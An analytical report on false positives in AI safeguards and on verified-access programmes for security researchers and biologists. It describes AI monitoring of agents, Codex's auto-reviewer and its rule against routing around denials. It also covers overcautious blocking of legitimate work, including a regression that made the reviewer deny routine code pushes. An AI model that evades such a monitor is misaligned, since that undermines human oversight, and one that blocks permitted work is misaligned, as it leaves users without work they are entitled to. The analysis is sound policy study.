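In July 2026, a change to a safeguard in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, seems to have made the safeguard reject a routine task that programmers perform many times a week. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands. It needs approval for anything beyond that, such as most network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that gives this decision to a second AI agent instead of the user. This reviewer protects users from harmful actions by their own agent, whereas the classifiers in earlier sections protect the public from harmful users, but the mistakes of both add up in the same way.

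In an illustrative sample from OpenAI's own use, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer therefore denied about 1% of the actions it reviewed, or 0.07% of all actions, and 0.03% of all actions led to an interruption. If interruptions are independent and occur at that rate, a run of 1,000 actions has a 26% chance of being interrupted at least once.

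Not all of those denials were mistakes. The team tested the reviewer on requests that OpenAI's staff had approved by hand, and it approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% were false positives if the staff's decisions are taken as correct, but Trębacz and colleagues note that people sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand, so the reviewer may have been right about some. The old arrangement interrupted users for approval 720 times in the sample, instead of three.

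Some customers generate far more reviews than others. In the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, one customer reported 12,092 turns in a month, most of them by the reviewer. If each reviewer turn was one review and the reviewer denied 1% of them, the rate at OpenAI, this customer would have had about 60 or more denials, compared with one for a customer with 100 reviews.

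The incident began with version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program, released on 9 July (Tech Dev Notes, *Codex CLI 0.144.0*, 2026). According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on a blog about Codex, this version gave the reviewer new instructions, and the reviewer began to treat normal pushes to private repositories as data theft. (A push uploads code changes to the server that stores the project.) On 13 July, version 0.144.2 restored the earlier reviewer. OpenAI's release note, quoted in the post, describes the change as "rolling back a prompting regression", meaning that the new instructions had made the reviewer worse.

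OpenAI's quoted statement confirms the fault and its reversal but doesn't mention pushes. The blog cites the release notes for 0.144.0 for that detail, but they are unlikely to describe the fault because OpenAI hadn't discovered it when it wrote them. The blog also gives no source for its claim that software publishing and password-changing scripts were blocked. The account of the pushes is still plausible. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, lists sending private data to untrusted destinations among the actions to block. A push sends private code to another computer, so a reviewer that doesn't recognise the destination as the user's own will treat the push as a leak.

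Under the rules in that documentation, a wrongly denied push would have been hard to get past. After a denial, Codex must not try to reach the same result another way. It can only ask the user or continue with a much safer alternative, and a push has almost none. The user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again. The next push would need a new approval.

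Codex also ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer denied 1% of requests independently, three denials in a row would occur about once in a million reviews, so the rule would almost never stop legitimate work. If the reviewer denied half of an agent's requests, the rule would end the turn after about 12 reviews on average, or after three if it denied all of them. The rule is sensible against an agent that keeps trying to do something dangerous, but during the July fault it would also have stopped legitimate work fastest where the reviewer was making the most mistakes.

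The blog gives no number of affected users or blocked pushes, so nobody can calculate an error rate for those four days. According to the blog, no set of tests can guarantee that new instructions will only improve a reviewer. That is true, but if the reviewer denied most pushes, testing it on a few dozen harmless ones would have been enough to reveal the fault.

### Flags on an account

The blog presents the July fault as the peak of a longer series of complaints, but most of them concern a different safeguard, the classifier that checks for signs that a Codex user is preparing a cyberattack. When this classifier fires, it can affect more than the current session. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* describes rerouting from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2, an older model less capable of hacking, as well as hidden answers and warnings that OpenAI has flagged the account.

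A later post on the same blog, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), summarises users' reports that the flags persist across unrelated sessions and that logging out doesn't clear them. Some users saw a warning that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", and got slower responses. If these reports are right, one misjudged session can affect a user's later work on a different project. The evidence is a small number of public bug reports, and none of the complaints listed in the two posts concerns a suspended account. We can't tell how common the problem is without knowing how many accounts OpenAI has flagged.

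The warning's wording suggests that the system counts flags, though neither post gives the number that triggers action. Any rule with a fixed limit on flags penalises users who send more requests. Suppose a company acts against an account after three flags, however long they take to accumulate, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless requests, with each error independent of the others.

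| Harmless requests sent | Wrong flags expected | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.7% |

The classifier is equally accurate for all three users, but the company would almost certainly act against the third. Clustered errors also put some light users at risk, because one misjudged file could produce three flags in three consecutive messages. Counting repeated blocks from the same conversation as one strike would prevent that.

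A company could instead act when flags exceed some share of a user's requests. This would protect heavy users with ordinary error rates but not specialists, as with the 5% filter from Anthropic's jailbreak bounty. The rule would also need a minimum number of requests, since one error in someone's first ten is 10%. Under either rule, a person would have to read the flagged requests before the company restricted the account.

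Users can report mistakes through a feedback button in Claude and a feedback command in Codex. Anthropic says these reports help it narrow its safeguards, but its help page on the Fable models doesn't give the number it upholds. Even a published reversal rate would cover only people who complained, and appeals on social media have the same limitation. Anthropic may have better data. According to Heloir Yan, it began keeping all requests to Fable 5 for 30 days when it released the model, partly to find false positives. If those records identify the account, Anthropic could count wrongful blocks per user in a sample without relying on complaints.

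OpenAI's main remedy for security professionals is to verify their identity and then loosen the classifier. According to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, some users with wrongly flagged accounts could not use this remedy because they were also blocked from verification.

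## Verified access for security professionals

When a penetration tester and an intruder send a model the same request, a classifier that reads only the request can't tell them apart. AI companies try to address this through trusted access, in which they check who a user is and what work they do, then loosen the safeguards for that account. OpenAI and Anthropic run such programmes for security professionals, and both expanded them several times during 2026.

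### What a check on the user adds

The check changes the base rate. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests for exploit code comes from an attacker, and that a company verifies the accounts that send 60% of the legitimate requests. A few attackers fool the company, so it also verifies the accounts behind 0.6% of the attackers' requests. Among verified accounts, the odds that a request comes from an attacker are then

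(1 × 0.006) / (999 × 0.6) ≈ 1 / 99,900

At the earlier cost of $50 per needless block, blocking all such requests cost less than answering them if an answered attack would add more than about $50,000 of harm. For verified accounts, that threshold rises to about $5 million, so the company can answer much of what it used to block.

The programme makes requests from everyone outside it more suspicious, because 99.4% of the attackers' requests remain there but only 40% of the legitimate ones do. The odds that a request outside the programme comes from an attacker are now about 1 to 400. Blocking therefore becomes the cheaper policy at about $20,000 of harm instead of $50,000. The company has more reason to block the professionals who remain outside, even though they haven't changed what they do.

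A passport check can confirm a user's identity, but not that the target's owner has agreed to the test. Permission changes with every job, and the companies mostly rely on users' promises to test only systems they own or are allowed to test. For its higher tiers, Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A member could still lie, but the company would know whose account to close. OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse, and it keeps other safeguards in place.

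### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme on 5 February 2026, when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it admitted that restrictions on ambiguous requests had "historically created friction for good-faith work". OpenAI began with a pilot that checked users' identities, and invited researchers who needed an even more permissive model to apply separately.

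In April, OpenAI added tiers and the first such model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview.

By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of how each responds. One request was for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. For an ordinary user, the safeguard flagged the chat, or GPT-5.5 declined and offered something safer, such as a script that checks which version is installed. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a demonstration server to try it on. It refused a follow-up request to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model,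 complied.

Even approved users could not get help with stealing passwords, hiding inside a network, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems. The first GPT-5.5-Cyber was hardly more capable than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse less. An update in June made it more permissive and more capable. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

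Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak, the security programme OpenAI launched in May. On 10 August the company added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red adds penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations can apply for it. By late November, the effect of each tier depended on the model, according to OpenAI.

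| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
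| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue can therefore choose between an older model that refuses less and the newest model with the same safeguards that apply to everyone else. OpenAI has said it is working to extend Blue to Astra.

Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key, a small device for logging in. Existing members had until 1 October to get a key or lose access. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that the identity-checking company Persona verifies organisations before OpenAI does its own review. Even after approval, restrictions stay in place until an administrator enables access for the right people or projects. In the Codex app, each user also has to turn on a switch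 that is off by default.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic ran two programmes from April. Project Glasswing gave access to Claude Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, while the original Cyber Verification Program (CVP) reduced the safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet for vetted teams. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two into a new CVP, as Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported. Every tier of the new CVP includes Mythos. The table shows the conditions in early December.

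| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a suspected flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, imitating attackers | The same kind of testing on power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
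| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

In October, Anthropic aimed to answer within seven business days. It now tries to be faster for Defense Access, but high demand has delayed Red Team reviews. An organisation waiting for a higher tier gets any lower tier it qualifies for in the meantime.

Some work stays off limits in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data. The program changes only the cyber safeguards, so a security researcher at a drug company would still be subject to the biology classifier.

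Under Anthropic's July rules, the classifiers' interruptions of incident response and malware reverse engineering are false positives, yet analysts who apply for Defense Access to avoid them must prove their identity. Anthropic intentionally blocks penetration testing, and Red Team Access gives penetration testers an exception.

Red Team Access also requires much more evidence. A testing firm needs a recognised accreditation, public credit for a recent discovery or membership of one of two industry bodies. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. All applicants must attest to security measures such as background checks and devices the organisation controls. Unless Anthropic raised the cap, a consultancy with 500 testers could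 put only 75 on this tier and would have to leave the rest on Defense Access.

At first, approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug-bounty research. A firm that tests clients' systems must apply again for each service it sells, and Anthropic aims to decide within about a week. Anthropic accepts managed services, where the firm's staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work they have reviewed. It also accepts some defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts. Members who serve clients without approval can lose all access.

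Anthropic also requires CVP members to let it keep their data, unless their organisation has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. Organisations on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, can currently join only with this exemption, because Bedrock doesn't yet let people review the requests that automated monitors flag.

### The coverage formula

A programme can help its members greatly and still leave most of a profession's work blocked. Let *f* be the rate at which a safeguard blocks a group's legitimate requests without verified access, and *r* the rate with it. If a share *c* of the group's legitimate requests goes through verified accounts, the group's new block rate is

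(1 − c)f + cr

This is the weighted sum again, with verified and unverified requests as the two groups. With f = 90%, c = 30% and r = 10%,

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66

The safeguard now blocks 10% of members' legitimate requests, down from 90%, but it still blocks 66% of the whole group's. The next table varies coverage and keeps the other two rates the same.

| Share of requests under verified access | Group's block rate | Share of the blocks that fall outside the programme |
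|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 100% |
| 10% | 82% | 99% |
| 30% | 66% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 26% | 69% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% |

At 30% coverage, cutting members' block rate from 10% to zero would reduce the group's overall rate by only three points, to 63%. Raising coverage to 40% would reduce it by eight points. A company that wants to help the whole profession should therefore admit more people before it works on reducing blocks for existing members, unless admitting more people would let in many more attackers.

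Blocks that used to fall on the whole profession now fall mainly on its unverified part.

Verified access can also cover only some of a member's requests. Anthropic ties approval to an organisation, so approval for a researcher's private account doesn't apply to their employer's account. OpenAI's programme has no effect when the switch is off, or when a Blue member uses GPT-6.2 Astra. If an approved researcher sends 60% of their requests with verified access and the rest without it, the same formula gives a personal block rate of 42%.

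### Admissions and the size of the profession

In September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). In June, Anthropic was expanding Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). Anthropic gives no membership figure for the CVP on its help pages, but the CVP probably has many more members than Glasswing had because individuals can join.

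About 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide in 2024, according to *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024), a study by ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals. If "thousands" means 10,000, Daybreak had admitted about 0.2% of them. If f is 90%, r is 10% and requests are spread evenly, that would lower the profession's block rate only from 90% to 89.9%.

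This comparison is too harsh on OpenAI, because many security workers write policies or train staff and never ask a model for an exploit. If only one in ten does work that the safeguards block, the 10,000 members would be 1.8% of the people affected. They are also likely to be unusually heavy users. If each sends 20 times as many requests as a professional outside the programme, members send about 27% of the group's requests, and the block rate falls to about 68%. Coverage could therefore be close to the 30% in the first example, even though more than 98% of the people affected would still face the old rate.

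Admissions have probably grown since September. OpenAI plans to spend $1 billion on subsidised access, training and support, starting with US organisations that have small security budgets, such as water utilities and community banks. But even if membership grew tenfold, it would cover less than a fifth of this narrower group.

### Evidence that verification reduces blocks

*Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often Claude Opus 5.5 was blocked on CyScenarioBench with and without verified access. The benchmark tests whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Anthropic ran the model five times on each of the ten challenges. The public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The safeguards for Defense Access blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded.

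Anthropic probably intended most of the 46 blocks, because a multistage attack is closer to red-team work than to defence. The fall from 100% to 92% may therefore be a better result for verified users than it looks. The rate also applies to whole attempts. If each attempt took 100 requests and blocks were independent, a 2.5% block rate per request would be enough to stop 92% of attempts. The four successes could all come from one easy challenge.

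A malware analyst therefore can't tell from the test what to expect from Defense Access. Anthropic could find out by running ordinary defensive tasks with both sets of safeguards. Where it has kept the data, it could also compare the block rate on each new member's account in the month before approval and the month after.

Claims Journal reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. They received a much stronger model along with looser safeguards, so the total doesn't show how much the looser safeguards contributed. It also doesn't cover requests that failed.

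Both companies warn that approved users may still be blocked. In July, Anthropic wrote in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and that approved users "may still experience blocks on legitimate work". Its current help page repeats the warning about blocks for all tiers. OpenAI tells members that a request may still fail if it seems too ambiguous to complete safely. Neither company gives a rate for these blocks, so the 10% in the coverage formula is only an illustration.

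Members can also lose access without having done anything wrong. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, which it called "our error", OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts and invited those users to apply again under its current rules. One of them, a member for more than a month, writes in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that the new check found the account ineligible and that support staff said they could not change the outcome. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reports losing access after one day.

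OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were affected, and the number can't be determined from the two threads. The fault may also have let in people who never qualified, in which case some of the removals were correct. Either way, a researcher who relies on verified access for routine work can't count on keeping it.

### Professionals outside the programmes

Independent researchers can join only the lower tiers, so a freelance penetration tester can't get either company's full exemption, even with a signed client contract. Anthropic used to be more open to such applicants. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), a blog post in German, describes the author's application from a private account in late September, when the application portal still listed basic penetration testing and red teaming as covered uses. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic limited new individual applicants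 to Defense Access.

Van de Meer had triggered the cyber classifier several times while tracking down an ordinary software crash. He applied for verified access with an official photo ID, a description of his work and links to public evidence, including the blog. He still supports the restriction, and writes that he would have worried more if there were none.

Neither company gives a specific reason on its help pages for excluding individuals from penetration testing. OpenAI's general principle, from *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), is that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". An organisation can offer more of all three than even an honest freelancer can, because it can run background checks, control its devices and name a manager who authorises each test.

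Small firms can apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier, but a tester who works alone can't meet its requirement for two certified testers. A firm founded six months ago will also struggle unless it has an accreditation or a recent published discovery. Firms that test clients' systems also need the second approval. OpenAI doesn't allow such firms to use Daybreak for client work either, and directs them to a separate partner programme.

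Anthropic treats client work separately because it considers direct access to the model the riskiest kind, since a malicious user can try to steer it. Anthropic said in August that the risk is much lower if users receive only a specific result, such as a patch. This explains why it accepts managed services before products with an open prompt. It doesn't explain why a consultancy that Anthropic has already vetted needs another approval before its own staff can work for a client, though its clients could include people Anthropic would never have admitted.

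Security is a small part of a product engineer's job. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry post by a senior product engineer who asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product he controls. Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. He objected to waiting days for a decision, giving up control of his data and sending a passport to get permission to protect his own service. He ended up using GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to confirm and fix the flaw.

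He might well qualify for Defense Access, and Anthropic has since shortened its target to two days. But Anthropic says nobody needs the CVP to patch a known issue in their own code. If he was only doing that, the block was a false positive by Anthropic's own standard, and the fix is a better classifier. He also wanted to check whether published exploits worked against his service, and Anthropic treats such testing as dual-use. An engineer who needs to do this twice a year may spend longer applying than doing the work, and many such engineers will probably never apply.

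Where people live can also exclude them. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or force the organisation to share its access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the Specialized tier, though Anthropic says it is working to admit more organisations abroad. These concerns are reasonable for a power-grid operator whose government could demand its login details, but they have nothing to do with whether a particular researcher in that country is honest.

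Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, while OpenAI counts defence and law-enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. A security contractor could therefore pass OpenAI's review and fail Anthropic's.

Some professionals could qualify but won't accept the conditions. They may not trust a company with their identity documents, or may have promised clients that no outsider will store their data. The companies' reasons for these conditions are stronger than critics like the product engineer acknowledge. OpenAI uses identity and work details to reduce the risk of misuse, and without them a verified account would be no different from any other. Anthropic keeps data to monitor for misuse and detect bad actors. Without records, it would have little chance of noticing that a member had lied about having permission.

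The security keys probably have a similar purpose. A criminal could avoid the identity check by stealing an account with loosened safeguards, and a physical key is much harder to steal remotely than a password. The requirement costs honest users some money and is less convenient, and people who lose every key and recovery code may lose the account for good.

Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the monitoring data in cloud systems they control, which would remove one objection. It had expected to offer this in the autumn, but the option was not yet generally available in early December. No similar change would help someone who refuses to show an ID.

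These rules also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Any programme with an admission test favours some defenders over others, although OpenAI's Fouad Matin had told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". A testing firm that waits months for approval may lose clients to one that got in early. OpenAI's subsidies partly offset this disadvantage for utilities and small banks, but they don't help an independent tester who can't apply for Red.

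Some people outside the programmes can get the model's findings without direct access to it. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. This is enough for an engineer who only wants the flaw fixed, but a researcher who has to write an exploit to convince a sceptical vendor that the flaw is serious still needs the model itself.

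## Verified access for biologists

Biologists who want looser safeguards have fewer options than security professionals. OpenAI and Anthropic each run one programme for the life sciences, mainly for institutions. Many of the blocks that professional biologists encounter are intentional, so better classifiers won't remove them. Anthropic kept such blocks on Fable 5 in August and said, as The Next Web reported, that trusted access would close the gap.

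### OpenAI's programme for selected institutions

OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives the terms. An institution that already has a service agreement with OpenAI can request an application through its account representative. OpenAI then considers the institution's governance, its biosafety and security controls, and what its researchers want to do. After approval, the models can give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. They still block anything associated with weaponisation or "other acute risks", and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

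OpenAI admits on the same page that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. It also says it is deliberately conservative about dual-use cases, which means much of this friction must come from intended blocks and safety margins rather than classifier mistakes. It doesn't say how often researchers are affected. The closest figure is from LatchBio's test, in which GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of routine tasks, but that test wasn't run from a member's account.

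A virologist with a personal ChatGPT subscription presumably has no account representative to ask, while a security researcher in the same position can apply for Daybreak Blue.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

In June, Anthropic planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Life Sciences Verification Program, announced in September, was more cautious. It offered Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards "designed for professional research and development activities" and kept all other safeguards in place. Mythos 5.1 runs classifiers in the same categories as Fable 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from the life-sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs. Approved biologists may therefore still run into blocks.

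The programme began small, and in late August Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants and was setting up the programme with the US government. The same announcement offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. To qualify, a lab's principal investigator had to verify that they held a post at an academic or nonprofit institution. Biologists and chemists were eligible for the subscriptions but still got only Opus models, so verifying their affiliations lowered the price without loosening any safeguards.

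In September, only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and IntuitionLabs described the life-sciences programme as an invite-only beta. By 9 November, any organisation doing beneficial biomedical research could apply for Mythos through an online form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls the programme "recently expanded". Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, invites "life sciences researchers" to apply, so it is unclear whether a scientist without an organisation could be admitted. The page lists no admission criteria, target decision time or number of members.

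The government's role is also unclear. The government helped Anthropic develop the programme and enrol the first participants, and is coordinating with it on access for organisations in other countries. Anthropic hasn't said whether officials review biologists' applications, as they do for the highest tier of its security programme.

| | OpenAI, life sciences | Anthropic, life sciences | Anthropic, security |
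|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biomedical research organisations, possibly individuals | Organisations, and individuals for the lowest tier |
| How to apply | Through an account representative | Online form | Online form |
| What approval loosens | Safeguards on dual-use biology | Biology safeguards on Mythos | Cyber safeguards on Opus, Sonnet and Mythos |
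| US government's part | None mentioned | Partner in development and enrolment | Joint review for the highest tier |

### What approved biologists gain

Mythos 5.1 designed proteins meant to bind to 12 biological targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories confirmed that nearly half of the designs worked, while 10% to 15% is typical in the field, according to Anthropic.

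Much of the benefit of verified access may come from the looser safeguards rather than the stronger model. On a 24-hour protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, so a protein designer might do nearly as well with an unrestricted Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet for approved security teams, but Anthropic presents the life-sciences programme only as a way to get Mythos.

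An average score can hide this benefit. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes this 0.7-point gap to Fable's safeguards. If the safeguards affected only one task in 50, removing them could raise the score on those tasks by 35 points.

Members also have to accept monitoring. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default. Some members of the security programme are exempt, but the product page lists no such exception for life scientists. A drug company may not want anyone else to store data on its unpublished compounds, even for a month.

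### Block rates inside the programmes

Neither company has published how often its safeguards block approved biologists. The small test of Defense Access provides some evidence for security users. The protein-design scores can't be used to estimate the rate for biologists, because Anthropic doesn't say which safeguards Mythos had during the test.

BioTIER could provide a first estimate, because it separates dual-use prompts for verified researchers from catastrophic ones. An evaluator could send both sets from an approved account and from an ordinary one. If the programme works as SecureBio would want, the approved account would get answers to the dual-use prompts and refusals for the catastrophic ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's safeguards hardly distinguished the two sets, so a programme that simply relaxed safeguards like these might give the approved account answers to both.

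Comparing members' block rates before and after approval would work here too, if the comparison included requests from their other accounts. It would still miss work they had stopped bringing to the model because they expected it to be blocked.

### Checking the scientist instead of the sequence

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose a more detailed system. They wrote it for biological design tools, such as models that design proteins, and based it on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify who their customers are. It works as follows:

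1. A researcher applies through their own institution. The institution confirms the person's identity, role and purpose, and checks government lists of people and organisations barred under sanctions or for terrorism.
2. The institution vouches for the researcher to the host, the organisation that runs the tool. The host grants access if it trusts the institution.
3. The host compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a match doesn't fit the researcher's declared purpose, the host can freeze the design until a person has reviewed it.
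4. The host also looks for patterns over time, such as repeated matches or work that drifts away from the declared purpose. A person, not a program, decides whether to suspend anyone.
5. Researchers who misuse the tool lose access, and other hosts can see their names on a shared list. An institution that repeatedly vouches for such people may lose access for all its staff.

The host can require more of institutions when a tool is more dangerous. It might give most research institutions access to a small protein model, but limit access to a model that designs whole genomes to those with strong oversight. Signs of strong oversight include a biosafety committee, a clean record and federally funded research.

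Feldman and colleagues prefer verified access to content filters because nobody can reliably tell whether a new protein is dangerous from its sequence. Users can reword a request to avoid a keyword filter. A search for similarity to known pathogens misses designs that resemble nothing known. Databases of protein functions are incomplete, and current methods can't reliably predict toxicity or the ability to cause disease. A strict filter would therefore block a lot of legitimate research and still miss new threats.

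That argument is weaker for chatbots. A protein-design tool may receive little more than a target structure and return an amino acid sequence, but a chatbot's user usually describes a task in words. Grok 4.6 could often tell requests to neutralise a toxin from requests to redesign it, so a request is sometimes informative. But users can lie about their purpose, so checking the user would help with chatbots too.

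The system still screens content, but the meaning of a match depends on the researcher's declared purpose. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, designs that resemble influenza proteins are normal from a vaccine developer but suspicious from someone who claims to study mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy. Suppose the screen flags 80% of an attacker's designs, 60% of an honest vaccine developer's and 0.5% of an honest mitochondria researcher's. A flag would then multiply the odds that the user is an attacker by 160 if they declared mitochondrial research, but only by 1.3 if they declared vaccine work.

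A sensible attacker would therefore claim to be developing a vaccine. To be convincing, they would need a job at an institution that works on vaccines, or someone there to vouch for them. This requirement keeps out most impostors but does little against a real vaccine researcher who means harm.

### Qualified scientists who mean harm

A degree and a university job show that someone can do biology but don't reveal their intentions. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before he could stand trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from. If the department was right, almost any institution in the field would have vouched for the attacker.

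Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including biological misuse. Some of these cases involved work by scientists that could have aided biological weapons. The objection is therefore not only historical, but "could have aided" doesn't establish intent, because much honest virology could also aid a weapons programme.

The report also can't show how common misuse is among scientists. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and a base rate would require a count of all the scientists who used Claude for similar work. Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. The biology cases therefore don't test the Life Sciences Verification Program, whose members use Mythos. They do show that people looking for dangerous help try the models that everyone can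 use, including the Opus models that handle biology requests blocked on Fable. Fable's safeguards may explain why the report found no biological misuse on it, but Fable was also available for less than three months of the period covered.

Vouching probably lowers the share of users who mean harm, but the approved users who do mean harm are likely to be more capable. Suppose that one outsider in 100,000 means harm, and that one in 1,000 of those could succeed with a model's help. Then one outsider in 100 million is dangerous. Among approved scientists, perhaps only one in a million means harm, but one in ten of those could succeed, so one in ten million is dangerous. An approved user is therefore ten times as likely to be dangerous as an outsider, despite being a tenth as likely to mean harm. With these invented figures, a programme with 10,000 members would still have only about one chance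 in 1,000 of including a dangerous person.

How serious this is depends on how much the model adds to an expert's abilities. If Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5.1 is right, the model most helps people with only basic training, whom vouching would keep out, and may add little for an expert working on a known pathogen. The worst case is an expert who wants to make something new and uses the model to do years of work in weeks, which is the kind of help a programme for advanced research gives everyone it admits.

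The institution may also be dishonest. A state with a secret weapons programme could put forward a real institute that has a biosafety committee and qualified staff. Sanctions lists would catch only institutes that a government already suspects.

### Monitoring after admission

Admission can't establish intent, so the host has to keep monitoring members. Suppose one of a programme's 10,000 members means harm. Each month, a monitoring system has an 80% chance of flagging that person and wrongly flags 1% of honest members. It flags about 100 honest scientists a month, so on average only about one flag in 126 is correct. If the errors were random, a rule that suspended everyone flagged would cut off about 11% of honest members within a year. In practice, it would probably suspend the same vaccine and pathogen researchers repeatedly.

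This supports Feldman and colleagues' insistence on human review, and a programme of that size could manage 100 reviews a month. But reviewers who see only the designs have the same difficulty as the classifier. An institution can find out more by asking, for example, which experiments the designs are for, who else works on them and whether a committee approved the project. Vouching may therefore be most useful after admission, because the host has someone to ask. Each review could still delay an honest scientist's work.

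A host that keeps records for only 30 days can't see the pattern if someone planning a weapon spreads the work over a year and divides it into ordinary-looking questions. It could keep flags and declared purposes for longer than conversations, but those records would reveal something about a company's secret research.

### How biology differs from security

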